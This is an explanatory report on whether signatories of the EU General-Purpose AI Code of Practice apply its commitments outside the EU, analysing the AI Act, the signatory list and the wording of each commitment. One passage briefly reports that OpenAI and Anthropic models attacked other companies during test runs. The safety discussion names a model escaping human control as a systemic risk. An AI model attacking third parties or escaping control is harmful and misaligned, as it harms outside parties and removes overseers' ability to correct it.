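# Do signatories of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice apply it worldwide?

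## What the code is and what worldwide application would mean

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. Following it lets a company show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, which all sell their models well beyond Europe. Because the code rests on EU law, a signatory might follow it only for what it offers in the EU, but it could also follow it everywhere. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because signatories give much of the relevant material to the regulator and not to the public.

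### The law behind the code

A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of training compute) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, so the category includes many models far smaller than the best-known ones. A model above the threshold may not count if it lacks generality, and a model below it may count if it is general enough.

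The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the EU market means, roughly, supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. The duties apply wherever the provider is based.

Under the current text of the law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers have four duties. They must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation ready for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting any rights reservation, which is a rightsholder's machine-readable refusal to have a work mined for training.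 They must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference site on the Act, lists further duties for providers of these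 models in *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level"; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Few companies are in this position. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the think tank interface, reported that the code's drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind, while about 33 models were already over the threshold. They call the discrepancy notable, but it is probably smaller than it looks because it compares companies with models, and a leading company usually has several models.

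Article 56 is the legal basis for the code. The Act's duties are broad so that they do not go out of date, and European standards bodies would normally supply the technical detail, which can take years. The experts wrote the code in eleven months to cover the time until standards exist. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants in the process, from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states.

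### Three chapters and twelve commitments

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters have one commitment each, and the safety and security chapter has ten. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third is for providers of systemic-risk models, although other providers may sign it if they name the models they will apply it to. The table condenses the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

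| Chapter | Commitment | What a signatory undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1. Documentation | Keep documentation on each model up to date; supply it to the AI Office on request and to companies that build on the model |
| Copyright | 1. Copyright policy | Write, update and carry out a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Safety and security | 1. Framework | Adopt, carry out and update a document on how it assesses and limits systemic risks; notify the AI Office of it |
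| | 2. Risk identification | Identify the systemic risks of the model and write scenarios for them |
| | 3. Risk analysis | Evaluate the model, estimate each risk and go on monitoring after release |
| | 4. Risk acceptance | Set criteria for acceptable risk and decide by them whether to proceed |
| | 5. Safety mitigations | Build in safeguards over the model's whole life |
| | 6. Security mitigations | Guard the model and its infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access |
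| | 7. Model Report | Report to the AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market |
| | 8. Responsibility | Assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company, with resources to match |
| | 9. Serious incidents | Track, document and report them to the authorities |
| | 10. Further records | Document all of this; publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where necessary |

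Under the commitments on safety and security, a signatory sets out its criteria for acceptable risk in its Framework, tests each model against them, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which none of the company's models has reached, and a margin for errors in testing. If a model fails, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess it again.

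The other two chapters are shorter and more administrative. Under the transparency chapter, signatories commit to keeping documentation for each version of a model for ten years after placing the model on the market, and to answering requests from companies that build on it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The copyright chapter has five measures, covering matters such as web crawlers and complaints from rightsholders. The code has no specific commitment on publishing a summary of training content, one of the four duties in Article 53. Every provider uses a separate AI Office template for that summary, whether or not it has signed the code, so a published summary is weak evidence that a company follows the code.

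### What signing gives a provider, and what it does not

The European Commission reports in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, where member states sit, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signing reduces paperwork and makes the regulator more predictable, because the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies and explain why those means suffice, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's one by one. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A company can sign only some chapters, as xAI did, but it loses these benefits for the chapters it leaves out. A signatory can withdraw at any time. If the text changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version.

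Signing the code does not settle whether a provider obeys the law. The code's statement of objectives, reproduced at the start of *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, includes the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Under Article 53, a provider may rely on a code to argue that it complies, but it does not get the "presumption of conformity" given to providers that meet a harmonised European standard, which the authorities initially assume are compliant. The limits are clearest in copyright, where a signatory can carry out every measure in the chapter and still lose an infringement case, because the courts decide what copyright law requires.

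According to the Commission, the code also creates no new obligations and does not extend those in the AI Act. If a signatory announced that it would follow a commitment in every country and then failed to do so in a matter outside the Act's scope, the Commission would have no grounds to fine it under the Act. The company would risk its reputation, and perhaps a claim under another country's consumer law if its statement had misled customers.

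### Dates and fines

The duties of model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the code came out. For the first year the Commission had no power to fine, and it told signatories that it would treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every commitment into effect. A signatory's failure to meet some commitments in that year is therefore weak evidence that it did not intend to keep them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

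Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, a company may treat two of its models differently because they have different deadlines rather than because of geography.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a later law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists no delay for model providers, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that their duties and the Commission's power to fine them stand as planned.

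A model provider can be fined up to 3% of its total worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit depends on worldwide turnover even though the duties attach to the EU market, so a company that earns a tenth of its revenue in the EU could in principle lose 30% of a year's EU revenue. This is a strong reason to comply in Europe, but it gives a company no direct reason to do the same elsewhere. If signatories do apply the code worldwide, they must have some other reason, perhaps the cost of running two systems or their own view of what is safe.

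### The Brussels effect and three separate questions

Lawyers and political scientists call the spread of EU rules abroad the Brussels effect, a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. In its *de jure* form, other states copy EU rules into their own law. In its *de facto* form, companies follow EU rules everywhere even though no foreign law requires it, typically because a single product for all markets is cheaper than a separate European one. Whether signatories apply the code worldwide is a question about the de facto form. The de jure form can still make the evidence harder to interpret, since a company that behaves the same way in Europe and in another country may be obeying a similar law there.

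Early opinions on whether the code would spread beyond the EU differed, at least in emphasis. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, thought the safety and security chapter might indicate which norms would shape global expectations for the most advanced models. Soder and Prović thought the code was designed less to export new rules than to give legal weight to norms that governments and companies had already accepted, for example at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They made an exception for the copyright measures, which come from specific EU law. Both assessments date from July 2025, before anyone could observe how signatories applied the code.

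If Soder and Prović are right, the safety commitments are the ones companies are most likely to follow worldwide, but also the ones for which the code deserves the least credit. Copyright would be a better test of the code's effect, because companies had less reason to respect European-style rights reservations across their whole business without it. Some of that practice is older than the code, though, since website owners were using robots.txt files to tell crawlers what to leave alone long before 2025.

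The phrase "applies the code worldwide" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a commitment, as worded, covers anything outside the EU. The text of the code and of the Act can answer that. The second is whether the signatory's practice outside the EU matches the commitment. The evidence for this is what the company publishes and how its products behave in different countries. The third is whether the company would act this way if the code did not exist. Answering that requires knowing when the practice began, what competitors who did not sign are doing, and what other laws apply.

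The answers can differ even for a single commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety policies of the kind the code calls a Framework before the code existed. Suppose one of them tests a new model under its policy and then sells the model in Germany and Brazil. The company signed the code to show compliance with duties that arise from supplying the model in the EU, so it may well have promised nothing about Brazil. In practice, though, Brazilian customers get a model that has gone through the same tests. The code cannot have caused a policy that came before it. At most it caused later additions, such as the more specific risk thresholds that Soder and Prović mention. The dates still leave some doubt about the influence of EU law, because a company may have written its policy in anticipation of that law.

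## Finding out who has signed, and which chapters

Judging whether a company has kept the code's commitments starts with checking that it signed them. The European Commission publishes the official list of signatories on its web page about the code and overwrites it with each update. A statement about who has signed therefore needs a date, and checking an earlier version of the list requires a saved copy.

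A company signs by sending a form to the AI Office. The European Commission wants the form signed by someone who can bind the company, such as a senior executive, and sets no deadline. It names signatories publicly only if they agree, so a company could have signed without being listed. That seems unlikely for a large developer, which would normally want customers to know. A missing name is therefore strong evidence, though not quite proof, that a company has not signed. A listed name is evidence only that the company has promised to follow the code. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere".

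### How the list has changed

| Date of copy | Signatories, not counting xAI | Change since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA added; re-inventa in place of Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | Eight small organisations gone; AI Studio Delta added |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

The European Commission announced the first signatories on 1 August 2025, and Kroet (2025) reported that there were 26. The Commission's export of the page, made three days later, lists their names. By April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories. One name had changed from Re-AuditIA to re-inventa, which could mean that an organisation renamed itself or that one left and another joined.

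On 1 August 2026 the European Commission listed only 21 companies. Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing were no longer on the list. The Commission gives no reason on the page. Its standing note that some signatories "may not appear immediately" explains late additions but not removals.

The eight may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have removed organisations that do not develop general-purpose models. The Office accepts signatures from providers and potential future providers, and none of the eight is well known as either. The names disappeared shortly before the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August 2026, which fits both explanations. A small organisation might have reconsidered at that point, and the AI Office might have wanted a list of the companies it would supervise. The reason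 matters little for worldwide application, since no large developer was among the eight.

The text of a saved copy may be older than the copy itself. This may be true of the April 2026 copy, which does not mention the Signatory Taskforce, a forum for signatories that the AI Office had already announced by then. The eight organisations could have left some time before the summer.

The AI Office's published list of taskforce members is a second way to check whether a company has signed the code. According to Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, the AI Office chairs the taskforce, membership is voluntary for signatories, and most have joined. A company on the list must have signed, but one missing from it may have signed too. The AI Office has also promised to register the taskforce's meetings and publish short summaries, subject to commercial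 confidentiality. Those summaries could eventually show how signatories interpret particular commitments.

What follows is based on the European Commission's list of 9 September 2026. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report from October, still names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories, which is some evidence that the largest companies have not left.

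### Who is on the list, and for which chapters

The Commission lists the signatories but not the chapters each one signed. It notes an exception only for xAI, which suggests that the other 21 signed every chapter that applies to them. The safety and security chapter is optional for companies without a systemic-risk model, and the list does not show which of the smaller signatories signed it.

The Commission does not mark which signatories have systemic-risk models either, so the grouping in the table below is an estimate. ANSA's *Amid controversy and pressure, EU code on AI models arrives* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples of such models, and Anthropic's Claude models compete directly with them. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI train large models, some of which probably exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations. It is less clear whether the large language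 models that Cohere and Domyn build for businesses exceed it.

| Systemic-risk model? | Signatories on 9 September 2026 | Chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All three |
| Almost certainly | xAI | Safety and security only |
| Probably | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | All three |
| Unclear | Cohere, Domyn | Transparency and copyright; safety and security if they have such a model or opted in |
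| Probably not | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | Transparency and copyright; safety and security only if they opted in |

By this estimate, seven signatories have systemic-risk models, which is within the range of 5 to 15 such providers that the drafters expected. Most of the evidence about worldwide practice will have to come from these seven, because they sell in many countries and attract the most outside scrutiny. Some of the others have little business outside the EU to which they could apply the code. Fastweb, for example, is an Italian telecoms operator whose customers are mostly in Italy.

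### xAI's partial signature

MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out* reports that the Commission has confirmed that companies may adhere to only parts of the code. xAI, the developer of Grok, is the only signatory the Commission lists as having done so. When it announced its decision on X in July 2025, xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the code's safety chapter. It described other parts of the Act and the code as harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions as overreach.

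The Commission says that, for the two chapters xAI did not sign, the company must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means". The Commission has not published a list of qualifying means, but it suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's own measures with the code's.

Suppose xAI had no complaints procedure for rightsholders. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the code, lists such a procedure among the measures in the copyright chapter. xAI would have to explain how it meets its duty without one. It can choose different measures, but they would still be compared with the chapters it rejected. Any extra requests for information from the AI Office may also cover changes to xAI's models after release.

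xAI has therefore made no promise under the code about copyright or documentation, in the EU or anywhere else. If it ignored a rights reservation, it might breach EU law but it would not breach a commitment. This makes xAI useful as a comparison. It competes with the largest signatories and faces the same law, but without the copyright commitment. If its handling of copyright turned out to resemble Google's or OpenAI's, that would be a reason to doubt that the code explains theirs. A difference would be harder to interpret, since the companies differ in many other ways.

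### Meta and the other absent developers

Meta, which develops the Llama models, announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that it would hold back the development and release of advanced models in Europe, and pointed to large European companies that had asked the Commission to delay the Act. According to UGGC Avocats, the Commission said that companies that did not sign would be subject to stricter controls.

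The main disagreement is about whether the code adds anything to the law. The Commission says it creates no new obligations, which is true in the sense that nobody has to sign. But the code is much more specific than the Act. For instance, Article 53 requires a provider to inform companies that build on its model, while the code gives signatories 14 days to answer those companies' requests. A company that thinks the Act requires less than the code has a reason not to sign, because the Commission will check signatories against the code.

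There is no sign that Meta has changed its mind about the general-purpose code, and its name is on none of the four dated copies of the list. However, the European Commission (2026) names Meta among the signatories of a different code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which helps companies meet the Act's rules on marking and labelling AI output. About 190 organisations had signed that code by the end of July 2026, and the total later reached 266. A headline saying that Meta has signed an EU code on AI could therefore be accurate but misleading. Meta's signature on the transparency code suggests that it objects to the contents of the general-purpose code rather than to signing EU codes on AI.

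The list also omits the best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent, as well as Apple and Nvidia, which both train language models. A company may be absent because it prefers to show compliance in its own way, thinks its models do not count as being on the EU market, or has not given the code much attention. The Chinese absences matter despite the lack of Chinese consumer products in Europe, because several of these companies publish models that European businesses can download and use without buying anything from the developer.

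### What companies said when they signed

A day after the code came out, Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and that OpenAI was still examining the text. Three weeks later, Google and OpenAI were on the list of signatories. TechInformed wrote that most of the biggest AI companies had signed "despite their misgivings".

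In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google acknowledges that the final text comes closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts did, but it remains concerned that the Act and the code will slow AI in Europe. It objects to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Meta raised overlapping objections and declined to sign. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company agrees with the code, since a company may sign because it thinks that is the easier way to deal with the regulator.

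If Google believes, as its objection suggests, that the copyright chapter already asks for more than EU law does, it has little reason to apply the chapter's measures where EU law does not apply, unless a single system for all countries is cheaper. This is an inference from one sentence in a company statement, and evidence about what Google's crawlers do would outweigh it.

Google's statement mentions only Europe and makes no promise about customers elsewhere. The company hopes the code will promote European citizens' and businesses' access to AI tools, estimates that AI could add 8% a year to the European economy by 2034, and worries about European competitiveness. Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* similarly presents the German company's decision to sign as support for a framework that suits the realities of building AI in Europe. Aleph Alpha had contributed to the drafting at the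 AI Office's invitation and was much more positive about the result than Google.

The European focus of these statements is weak evidence that the companies intended to follow the code only in Europe. A company writing about an EU code for an EU audience will naturally talk about the EU, whatever it plans to do elsewhere. The statements also don't show that the companies intended to follow the code worldwide, so a claim that Google promised to do so would need another source.

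Anthropic welcomed the code in July 2025 and said that the Framework it would write would build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy from 2023, so by its own account part of what it does under the code predates the code. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in the same month that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents. Amazon and Mistral AI have been on the list of signatories from the beginning.

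A year later, OpenAI set out how its work on safety, security and transparency aligns with the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). The article appeared on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to impose fines. A company can align its work with a code by changing what it does or by describing what it already does in the code's terms. The best way to tell which has happened is to check when each practice began.

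### What non-signatories still have to do

Refusing the code does not release a company from any duty under the AI Act. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, infers from the AI Office's first requests for information that the office expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The office also expects them to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk and to have appointed a representative. If he is right, the office assesses even companies that rejected the code against it, although the safety and security chapter would matter only for those with systemic-risk models. His firm has an interest in providers taking these requests seriously, but his account agrees with the Commission's advice on gap analysis.

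The requests are the best available evidence of how the AI Office treats companies on and off the signatory list. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety and security, including independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis, a deadline and the possible fines for false or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

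The second set depended on summaries and informal talks, and signing the code was not one of the criteria, so signatories may be among the recipients. But the list has only 22 names, including xAI, so even if all of them received a request, at least nine of the companies contacted had not signed. Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, did not name the recipients when she spoke to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Arab 48 reports that they included Chinese companies, which suggests that the AI Office thinks the Act can apply to Chinese developers even though none has signed the code.

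Companies that sign can still face inquiries from the regulator. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code, for information after they admitted that their models had attacked other companies during test runs. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, did expect signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

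Non-signatories are of limited use as a comparison group because the Act can apply to them too. Meta and DeepSeek have not promised to follow the code, but if they place models on the EU market, they have to obey the Act, as do signatories such as OpenAI. Comparing the two groups could therefore show an effect of signing, but not the effect of the Act. If there is no difference, the Act may have changed both groups' behavior in similar ways, or neither the Act nor the code may have changed much.

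### Common errors

The number of signatories is a misleading measure of the Code's reach. The first list counted Amazon and Lawise as one signatory each. The total later fell from 28 to 21, but the seven companies that probably have systemic-risk models were on the list in both August 2025 and September 2026. The share of AI use that signatories account for would be a much better measure. Where there are no reliable figures for that share, it is better to go through the largest developers one by one than to give a total.

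Another mistake is to treat xAI as a full signatory. Bertuzzi correctly named xAI alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as having signed, but someone who read only that might not realise that xAI made no copyright commitments under the code. The Commission notes this limitation in a separate sentence below its list, which is easy to leave out when copying the names into a table. Because of the limitation, totals can differ by one, depending on whether the writer counts xAI.

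Old lists can also mislead. The August 2025 version includes eight organisations that are no longer listed and omits Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and AI Studio Delta, which have since been added. Company announcements show only an intention to sign, and the Commission's list is the place to confirm a signature. Google wrote that it "will" sign, and UGGC Avocats reported at a similar stage that OpenAI had hinted it would. Both companies did sign.

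Some sources also overstate the legal effect of signing. UGGC Avocats wrote that adhering to the code should bring a presumption of compliance, but Article 53 reserves that presumption for providers that meet a harmonised standard.

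## Reading where each commitment applies

The code has no general clause on where it applies, so readers have to work out its geographic limits from the wording of each commitment and from the AI Act's definitions, which much of that wording relies on.

### What counts as the market

The most important term is "placing on the market", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as "the first making available" of an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, even if nobody pays. The Digital Omnibus left both definitions unchanged, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*.

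Under these definitions, a company places each model on the market only once, and any later supply in the EU counts as making it available. A free chatbot counts, as a paid service does, if the company offers it as part of its business. "The market" always means the EU market, even where the text does not repeat the word "Union". Launching a model in Brazil therefore does not place it on the market in the Act's sense.

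Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, a provider's duties depend on where it supplies the model, regardless of where the provider is located. OpenAI, an American company, therefore has the same duties as the French company Mistral AI for a model it supplies in the EU. If Mistral AI developed a model and sold it only in Brazil, it would have no duties as the provider of that model.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can place a model on the EU market simply by offering it there through a programming interface, cloud service, public repository, web chatbot or mobile app, among other ways. The Commission also regards a model as being on the EU market once a company outside the EU builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. It holds the original developer responsible unless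 the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The position before launch is less clear. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. But the European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and it expects providers to apply their copyright policy and assess systemic risks from that point. These positions are compatible if the duties depend on an EU launch but cover earlier work on the same model. Only companies planning an EU launch would then have to meet the duties from the start of pre-training. This reading is plausible, but the Commission does not explain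 the matter this way. If it is right, an EU launch can create duties about work done in another country many months before.

### Why the code uses the Act's definitions

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) states in its glossary that any term defined in Article 3 of the Act has the Act's meaning, which prevails over any competing interpretation. So when signatories promise to write a Model Report before "placing a model on the market", they mean the EU market. Signatories also accept that they should interpret the chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. Since "AI Office" in the Act means the Commission, this is a good reason to use the Commission's guidelines when reading the code.

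*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) uses the full phrase "Union market" when describing the copyright policy. AGORA's copy of the transparency chapter has only "the market", but signatories make that chapter's one commitment to fulfil their documentation duties under Article 53, which apply only to companies that supply the EU. The Future of Life Institute likewise summarises the chapter as covering every model "distributed within the EU", apart from exempt open-source models.

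The code's purpose also supports reading its terms no more broadly than the Act's, since a company can demonstrate compliance with the Act without a broader reading.

### Offerings, models and organisations

A commitment triggered by an EU launch can still affect customers elsewhere, depending on whether it applies to an offering in one market, to a model, or to the whole organisation.

Terms of use, for example, apply to a particular offering, so a signatory can write one set for European customers and another for everyone else, with only the extra work of maintaining both. Safety testing applies to a model, so its benefits reach customers wherever the signatory sells that model. Assigning responsibility for systemic risk to a board committee applies to the whole organisation, and a company usually has only one board.

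To avoid this by making a separate model for each market, a signatory would need a separate pre-training run, which is very expensive for a systemic-risk model. The European Commission treats all further development by the provider after the large pre-training run as part of the same model, so a version that the signatory fine-tunes for Brazil is still the same model as the European version. Samwald and colleagues also use "model" broadly. When signatories assess systemic risk, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, widely used ones and those with few or no safeguards.

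The table classifies the commitments on this basis. The last column shows whether a signatory could apply a commitment only in the EU and still comply with its wording. It does not describe what any company does.

| Commitment | Trigger | Attaches to | Could a signatory confine it to the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1: documentation | Placing a model on the EU market | Model | Mostly. The documents describe a model sold everywhere, but the promise to share them covers only the AI Office and companies building for the EU |
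| Copyright 1, Measure 1.1: policy | Placing a model on the EU market | Model | Yes, for models that it sells only elsewhere |
| Copyright 1, Measures 1.2 and 1.3: crawling | Collecting training data from the web | Model, through its training data | Only with separate data for separate models |
| Copyright 1, Measure 1.4: outputs | Supplying the model, alone or in a product | Model or offering | Yes for filters and terms of use; no for safeguards trained into the model |
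| Copyright 1, Measure 1.5: complaints | Having commitments under the chapter | Organisation | Not by the complainant's country, since the measure covers all "affected rightsholders" |
| Safety 1: Framework | Notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model | Organisation | No for the document; arguable for some of the practices in it |
| Safety 2 and 3: identifying and analysing risks | Full process before the EU launch; lighter checks throughout | Model | No for tests of the model; yes for the harms it considers |
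| Safety 4: accepting risks | Going ahead with development, supply or use | Model | Disputed |
| Safety 5: safety mitigations | The model's whole lifecycle | Model or offering | No for training; sometimes for filters and staged access |
| Safety 6: security mitigations | The lifecycle, until the signatory deletes the model or releases it for download | Model, wherever copies exist | No |
| Safety 7: Model Report | Placing a model on the EU market | Model | Only the AI Office receives it, but it probably has to cover versions in use elsewhere |
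| Safety 8: responsibility | Having a systemic-risk model | Organisation | No |
| Safety 9: serious incidents | An incident involving the model | Model | Unclear for harm outside the EU |
| Safety 10: further records | Placing a model on the EU market | Model and organisation | Yes for records; no for summaries on a public website |

Security is the clearest example of a commitment that a signatory cannot confine to Europe. Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to keep a register of all devices and locations that store an unreleased model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied them from a data centre in São Paulo could run the model anywhere, so protecting only the European copies would achieve very little. Models less capable than one that anybody can already download are exempt.

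Copyright is more complicated because the commitments take effect at different times. The copyright policy covers the models that a signatory places on the EU market, but crawlers collect the training data long before that, often before the company has decided which models to train on it or where to sell them. To limit its crawling commitments to the EU, a signatory would have to keep two collections of data and train its European model only on the one collected under the Code's rules.

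The crawling measures are partly international and partly European. In Measure 1.3, Peukert and Castets-Renard commit signatories to using crawlers that follow robots.txt, a technical standard for websites worldwide, and make no exception for sites outside Europe. A Brazilian newspaper with a robots.txt file should therefore benefit. Even if the measure's purpose is to respect rights reservations under the EU's copyright directive, that is a weak reason in practice to disregard files on sites outside Europe, because a robots.txt file gives crawlers instructions and does not normally mention which country's law the owner has in mind.

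By contrast, the list of piracy sites that crawlers must avoid comes only from courts and public authorities in the EU and the European Economic Area, which adds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A site that only a Brazilian court had found to be infringing would not be on it. The chapter also makes signatories responsible for checking national law before they do anything relevant to copyright "in the territory of the relevant Member State". Copyright is territorial, and this wording leaves open whether EU rules apply to training abroad, which recital 106 of the Act addresses.

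Under the transparency commitment, signatories promise to answer requests from "downstream providers". Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a downstream provider is a provider of an AI system, meaning someone who places the system on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU. The commitment therefore doesn't cover requests from a software company that builds on the model but sells only in Brazil. This reading fits the purpose of the information, which is partly to help recipients meet their own duties under the Act.

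### The narrow reading and the broad reading

The hardest wording to interpret is in the safety and security chapter. There are two main ways to read it.

On the narrow reading, signatories promise only what the Act requires. They commit to managing risks to the EU from models they supply there, and make no commitments about what they do elsewhere. Samwald and colleagues state at the start of the chapter that the code aims to protect "against harmful effects of AI in the Union". The Act defines systemic risk as having "a significant impact on the Union market", and the chapter lists such an impact among the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The Commission's position that the code does not extend the Act also supports this reading.

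On the broad reading, signatories promise to manage the risks of their most capable models wherever they develop or use them. Under Measure 1.1, signatories must take into account the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". Under the stricter Measure 4.2, they may go ahead with development, supply or use only if they have found the systemic risks acceptable. The glossary defines use as use by the signatory "or other actors", with no mention of place, so it includes use by a customer in Brazil, outside the EU market.

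Signatories also agree to a principle of interpretation that supports both readings. They will interpret the commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and this favours the broad reading. But when it is unclear which risks count, they will follow the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to the EU market and so favours the narrow one.

#### Testing the narrow reading

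The words "developing" and "using" count against the narrow reading but do not refute it. Its defenders can reply that "using" covers cases with an EU connection. The European Commission regards some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example where a company needs the model to provide a service to others or where its use affects people's rights in the EU. "Developing" could cover work leading up to an EU launch. On this account, both words have a meaning even if the code does not apply in Brazil.

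A more serious difficulty is that many of the relevant risks cross borders. Samwald and colleagues name four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppose a signatory applied its safeguards against cyberattacks only to European customers. Someone in Brazil could use the unprotected service to attack a hospital in Lisbon. The signatory would have to consider this harm even on the narrow reading, because it would occur in the EU. The same is true of a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control, so even someone who cares only about harm to Europe has a strong reason to want safeguards against these three risks everywhere.

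The narrow reading makes a difference for harm that stays in one place. For example, a campaign that uses a model to manipulate voters in a Brazilian election could do great damage in Brazil without having a significant impact on the EU market. A signatory could leave it out of its risk scenarios and still keep its promise. But it would have to examine the model's general ability to manipulate people, because manipulation is one of the four risks. Some of the resulting safeguards would probably help Brazilian voters too.

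#### Testing the broad reading

The same example counts against the broad reading. If signatories had promised to manage serious harm anywhere, a manipulated election in Brazil would clearly qualify. Under the definition, it qualifies only if its effects reach the EU market in some way. Signatories are not asked anywhere in the chapter to consider the interests of people outside the EU for their own sake.

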